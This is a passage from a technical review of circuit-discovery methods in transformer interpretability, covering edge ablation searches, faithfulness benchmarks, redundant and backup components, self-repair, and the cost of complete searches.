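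### How a search builds the graph

In a transformer's graph, an edge usually runs from each attention head or MLP block to every later head or block that reads its output. Even small models have many edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 80,581 in Pythia-410M.

A widely used automated method, ACDC, tests the edges one after another. It runs the model on a prompt but replaces the signal along one edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information the task needs. If the output distribution changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. For Pythia-410M, Makou and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.00025 and kept 4.3% of the edges. The circuit's output differed from the full model's by 0.29 on the same scale, over a thousand times the threshold, because the search had made about 77,000 deletions,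 each with a small effect.

Testing every edge takes many runs. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients or train a mask that turns all the edges up and down together. *MIB* compares them by a score it calls faithfulness, which here concerns only the output on one task:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

In this formula, m measures the preference between two answers, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit with f = 1 reproduces the full network's preference. The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and reports the area between the resulting curve and 1, so 0 is the best score. These are some of the scores for the task of naming the recipient:

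| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate of the same effects | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gradient estimate averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Exact patching does much worse on Qwen than a method that only estimates its results, although it should do better. It ran on fewer examples, which may explain the gap. Another explanation, suggested in the benchmark paper, is that the effect of removing one edge may be a poor guide to the effect of removing several. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the true edges worse than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is a perfect ranking).

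### Effects on the output and on the next component

These methods score an edge by its effect on the final output. A search can instead score a component by its effect on the next component, and Mueller found a case in Pythia 70M where this made a large difference. After a list with items numbered 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts "4". Mueller and several colleagues had already built a circuit for this behavior from sparse autoencoder features, keeping those with a large enough effect on the answer. The circuit combined a mechanism that copies patterns from earlier in the text with a succession mechanism, which promotes the next item in an ordered sequence. But the succession feature, in the attention block of layer 3, had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not show how the model recognizes a sequence.

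Mueller repeated the search but changed the target from the answer to the activation of the succession feature. The new circuit contained features in layer 0 that detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 that detect lists of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 that detect increasing lists. A second route went from features that respond to all commas, through features for commas in lists of numbers, to features for the lists themselves.

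A search can miss a whole stage of a computation in this way even when no effects cancel, because effects can shrink along a chain until they fall below the search's threshold. If ten detectors each supply a tenth of the succession feature's activation, and that feature supplies 40% of the preference for "4", each detector contributes only 4% of the preference. A search that keeps effects above 5% then drops all ten detectors, even though the feature would be inactive without them.

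One case shows that scoring features by their effect on the output can miss a stage, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Mueller also labeled the features by hand. The link from a detector to the succession feature doesn't guarantee that the detector affects the answer, because the answer can depend on the succession feature, and that feature on the detector, without the answer depending on the detector.

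Scoring by the next component also has drawbacks. The new circuit included features for numbers inside citation brackets, which may only reflect the sample of texts. If a search kept every local effect, the graph would soon be too large to read. Mueller compromises by keeping some local links and using more varied texts to filter out the incidental ones.

### Two stones and one bottle

Redundant causes can also make a search miss components. In an example from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have broken the bottle, the breakage is overdetermined, meaning it has several causes at once, each sufficient by itself. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle before Billy's can hit it. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause prevents a backup from acting.

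Let A₁ be 1 if Suzy throws, A₂ be 1 if Billy throws, and B be 1 if the bottle breaks. For overdetermination, the equation is an OR gate:

B = max(A₁, A₂).

For preemption, let H be 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle:

- H = min(A₂, 1 − A₁)
- B = max(A₁, H)

| Who throws | B, if the rocks arrive together | H, if Suzy's arrives first | B, if Suzy's arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
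| Only Billy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Suzy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw, and an experimenter removes one throw at a time. With simultaneous rocks, B stays at 1 either way, so the search misses both causes. With preemption, removing Billy's throw changes no other variable, so the search misses him. Mueller writes that it would still find Suzy's throw. That is right if the search also measures H, which rises from 0 to 1 when her throw is removed, or if the backup is imperfect. For example, if Billy's rock could do only 90% of the damage, removing Suzy's throw would lower B from 1 to 0.9. But if the backup is perfect and the search measures only B, it misses both throws.

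Starting with no throws reveals both causes, because adding either throw raises B from 0 to 1. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalize this to circuits. Corrupting one signal in a normal run finds AND gates, where every input is necessary, but misses OR gates. Restoring one signal in a corrupted run does the reverse. Both procedures find inputs whose effects add. Most circuit searches only corrupt signals, so they miss OR gates.

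Redundancy doesn't make a causal graph inconsistent. The OR equation gives the right value of B for all four combinations of throws, and also does so for preemption if the graph leaves out H. But a search that simplifies the graph can introduce an error. ACDC would delete one of the two edges because doing so doesn't change B, then keep the other because deleting it would. The resulting equation, B = A₁, is correct when both throw but wrong when only Billy throws. So redundancy can make a search miss a correct graph even though one exists, whereas no equations work for the broken two-valued chains discussed earlier.

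### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers first described backups in language models when they studied the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to name the recipient. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. When researchers ablated them, other heads took over. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026).

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
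|---|---|---|
| Preference for the right name | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Direct contribution of eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |

Removing the name movers reduced the model's preference by only 11%. When Gong and colleagues also held the backups at the outputs they have in the intact model, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

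*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knocked out a whole attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated by increasing its effect. This surprised the researchers, because such damage never occurs in ordinary use and the capacity to compensate looks like a waste of parameters.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also looked for self-repair, in individual heads on general text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. If a head directly adds 1 to a word's score, and removing the head lowers that score by only 0.7, the rest of the model has repaired 30% of the loss. Many heads in later layers showed some repair across model sizes and families, but it was imperfect.

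A second complete circuit is harder to find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent whether something is animate. In each model, the researchers removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and searched the remaining edges for a replacement. The best replacement in any model had a faithfulness of 0.0004. The removed circuits may have contained their own backup components, so the result is stronger evidence against a separate spare circuit than against backups in general.

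### A backup in a fixed graph

A fixed graph can describe a component that acts only after another is removed, because ablation changes the network's activations but not its weights. Billy's rock follows H = min(A₂, 1 − A₁) whether or not Suzy throws. Likewise, a backup head follows the same equation before and after an ablation but receives different inputs.

A graph has to include the backups if it covers ablating the name movers, but it can omit them if it covers only edits that never trigger them. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers from both the full model and a circuit, then comparing the loss of preference. The two losses differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups. Adding the eight heads that their method selected reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads instead gave a difference of 0.50.

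A search confined to the intact model can't find a perfectly dormant backup, as Gong and colleagues prove. A small example shows why. Let s be the primary component, b its backup and n a unit that does nothing. All three equal 1, and the output is

Y = s + (1 − s)b.

While s is 1, changing b or n leaves Y at 1, and the gradient of Y with respect to either is 0, so measuring one unit at a time can't distinguish b from n. Once s is 0, Y equals b, so removing b lowers Y from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

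Gong and colleagues therefore rank each head by how much its ablation effect grows after the primary components are removed. In GPT-2 Small, this method placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depends on removing the right components first. When they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 to do similar damage to the output, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance.

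Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a connection that was active all along. They studied four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, Ahmad and colleagues turned it down by degrees. On their scale, λ is 1 for the normal signal and −1 for the signal from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, with 0 halfway between. They then fitted a straight line to the contribution of each later unit r:

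E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −2. The unit contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 when λ is 0, and 3 when λ is −1. It normally pushes against the correct verdict and seems to act as a backup when the main signal weakens, but the same equation gives all three values. If the unit switched on only when the signal was weak, its contribution would stay constant until the signal fell to some threshold, and then rise.

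Of 81 units that the main signal can reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two new values with a median error of at most 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for naming the recipient, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Gong's measurements are consistent with these results in one respect, since the eight backups already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers.

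Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units. The response follows a straight line only between the signal's two natural values and levels off beyond them. Ahmad and colleagues also note that their tests don't rule out some other smooth curve. The shape matters less for a causal graph than for the theory of self-repair, because a switch and a straight line are both fixed equations, and both need an arrow from the main signal to the later unit.

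### Whether simultaneous overdetermination has turned up

In 2024, Mueller could cite examples of preemption in language models but not of simultaneous overdetermination, in which several components are active together and any one of them would be enough to produce the output. He expected the effects of redundant components usually to add up, so that removing any one of them would lower the output slightly and reveal its role. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats overdetermination and redundancy as the same thing and calls it ubiquitous in neural networks, but a search that tests one component at a time misses redundancy only in Mueller's narrower sense.

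Chen and colleagues have come closest to finding it in an ordinary language model. They searched GPT-2 Small by corrupting signals and by restoring them, then sorted the edges:

- Edges that only the corrupting search found count as inputs to AND gates.
- Edges that only the restoring search found count as inputs to OR gates.
- Edges that both found count as inputs that add up.

With ACDC, the three groups were nearly equal in size. Removing a single OR edge had little effect on the output. The OR edges into any one component almost always came from heads with the same function, as expected of interchangeable causes, while AND edges typically came from heads with different functions.

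The small effect of removing one OR edge follows partly from how the group is defined, because an edge enters it only if the corrupting search passed it over. The proportions of each kind of edge also depend on the search method. With trained masks, additive edges were much more common, and additive gates contributed significantly more to the output than the other two kinds. This sorting also can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, since without H in the graph both follow the same OR equation. Chen and colleagues describe OR gates as typically linking backup paths, and some of those may be the backup heads that researchers already knew about.

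*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a clearer pattern in a network with a purpose-built architecture. Ablating one readable unit had a negligible effect on next-word predictions (less than 0.001 nats), but ablating a block of units did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The paper recommends removing a feature's direction from all the units at once, since training spreads each feature across many of them. Standard models may not behave the same way.

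*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of a set of 12 neurons on two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. Patching in the neurons' activations from a question that asks only for the country can make the model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Across three small language models, patching all 12 neurons shifted the preference to the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the shift alone.

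If replacing either of two groups of neurons destroys the answer "Paris", then "Paris" needs both groups, as in an AND gate, so it is not overdetermined. Only the substitute answer, "France", is overdetermined, and only when an experimenter has patched in both groups, since either patch alone would produce it.

The effects on the underlying preference were mostly additive. The rescaled sum of the neurons' separate effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Two separate subsets were more often sufficient when the model's initial preference was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.

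Additive effects can still overdetermine the model's top answer. Suppose three heads each add 1 to the preference for the right name, and the model gives that name whenever the total is above 0. Any one head is then enough, so removing one doesn't change the answer. But the preference falls from 3 to 2, so a search that scores the preference finds all three. This mild overdetermination is probably common. There is some evidence in GPT-2 Small for the kind that neither measure detects, but none of these studies has isolated a group of components in a standard language model and shown that all are active, that any one suffices, and that none is a backup that takes over only when another fails.

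### How much circuits depend on the test

An attribution graph traces how much each neuron or feature contributes to the answer on one prompt. Researchers check such graphs by perturbing a group of nodes. Yavuz discusses an example from the company Goodfire, in which Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After the researchers removed 18 neurons they had found with an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

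Yavuz, who did not test those 18 neurons, found that a group can pass this kind of check without carrying anything specific to the question. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero lowered the preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Their activations were typically about 2.5 in magnitude and varied by only about 0.1 between questions, so zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the model's answers depend on. In a high-level graph for these questions, that signal would be a constant in an equation rather than a variable.

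The type of ablation also affects which circuit a search finds. On the task of naming the recipient, *MIB* gives a gradient search in GPT-2 Small a score of 0.03 when it uses values from a contrasting prompt and 0.29 when it uses average activations. The benchmark evaluates every circuit with contrasting prompts, which favors the first version. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), however, reached the same conclusions when it repeated its experiments with average activations instead of zeros. It also compared each circuit with a control set of components, because removing any part of a model reduces its capacity.

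Makou and colleagues changed the inputs instead. Their models had to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, the model should predict D next. They drew three samples of words from each of four frequency bands and three from a mixture, and used five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rarer words were larger. Edges found for only one band also helped with the others, so these differences are weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. In the four larger models, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different edges. When two edges can do the same job, a small difference in the data may determine which one ACDC deletes.

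Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules with different groups of components, and the tests detected the difference. Searching in both directions may reduce arbitrary variation between runs. Chen and colleagues found that it lowered the average difference between two runs by about 22 edges for ACDC circuits with 1,000 edges on the task of naming the recipient.

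*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap if two largely separate sets of edges make nearly the same contribution. The theorem assumes this redundancy, so it doesn't establish how common such redundancy is.

A circuit's score also depends on which edges the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search deleted. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. When they kept only those edges, the gradient method that does best on *MIB* recovered 2% to 15% of the accuracy of their larger models, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. They attribute this gap to disconnected edges, which the gradient method can select because it ranks each edge separately. The ranking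 of search methods on one benchmark may therefore not hold for another task and scoring method.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the output must stay the same under every combination of ablations of the parts the circuit omits. Suppose two omitted components add 3 and −3 to the output. Removing both changes nothing, so the circuit passes an ordinary test, but removing only one changes the output by 3. The method tries random combinations and searches for the most damaging ones. Even this test would not reveal a missing backup. If a circuit keeps Suzy's throw and omits Billy's, the bottle breaks whichever omitted parts are ablated. To find Billy's throw, the experimenter has to remove something the circuit keeps.

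### The cost of a complete search

Finding every redundant cause may require testing combinations of components, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of any size. Yavuz could test every subset only because there were just 12 neurons.

There is also a general reason to doubt that a clever method could avoid this for all networks. If some units normally have the value 1 and ablation sets them to 0, the later layers of a network can compute any logical formula from those units. Deciding whether some combination of ablations makes the output "true" then means deciding whether the formula has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. Trained networks may be much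 easier than the worst case, but a search that tests one edge at a time does not guarantee that it has found everything.

Researchers can get by with fewer measurements if they already know part of the circuit. Once Gong and colleagues had removed the three name movers, they needed only two measurements for each of the other 141 heads. In simultaneous overdetermination, researchers have no such starting point, because no member of the group stands out.

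Training a network with fewer connections also makes the search easier. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most weights forced to zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar training loss. Ablating the few nodes in these circuits severely damaged performance even with the rest of the network intact, which shows that the circuits were necessary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, unlike in ordinary models.

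Finding a small graph in a sparse network doesn't show that an ordinary network has one. To connect the two, the 2025 study trains a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that translate activations between them at each stage. Training requires the combined system to keep working when a signal passes through a mixture of sparse and ordinary layers. An experimenter can then look for a variable in the sparse model, edit it, and use the maps to make the corresponding edit in the ordinary model.
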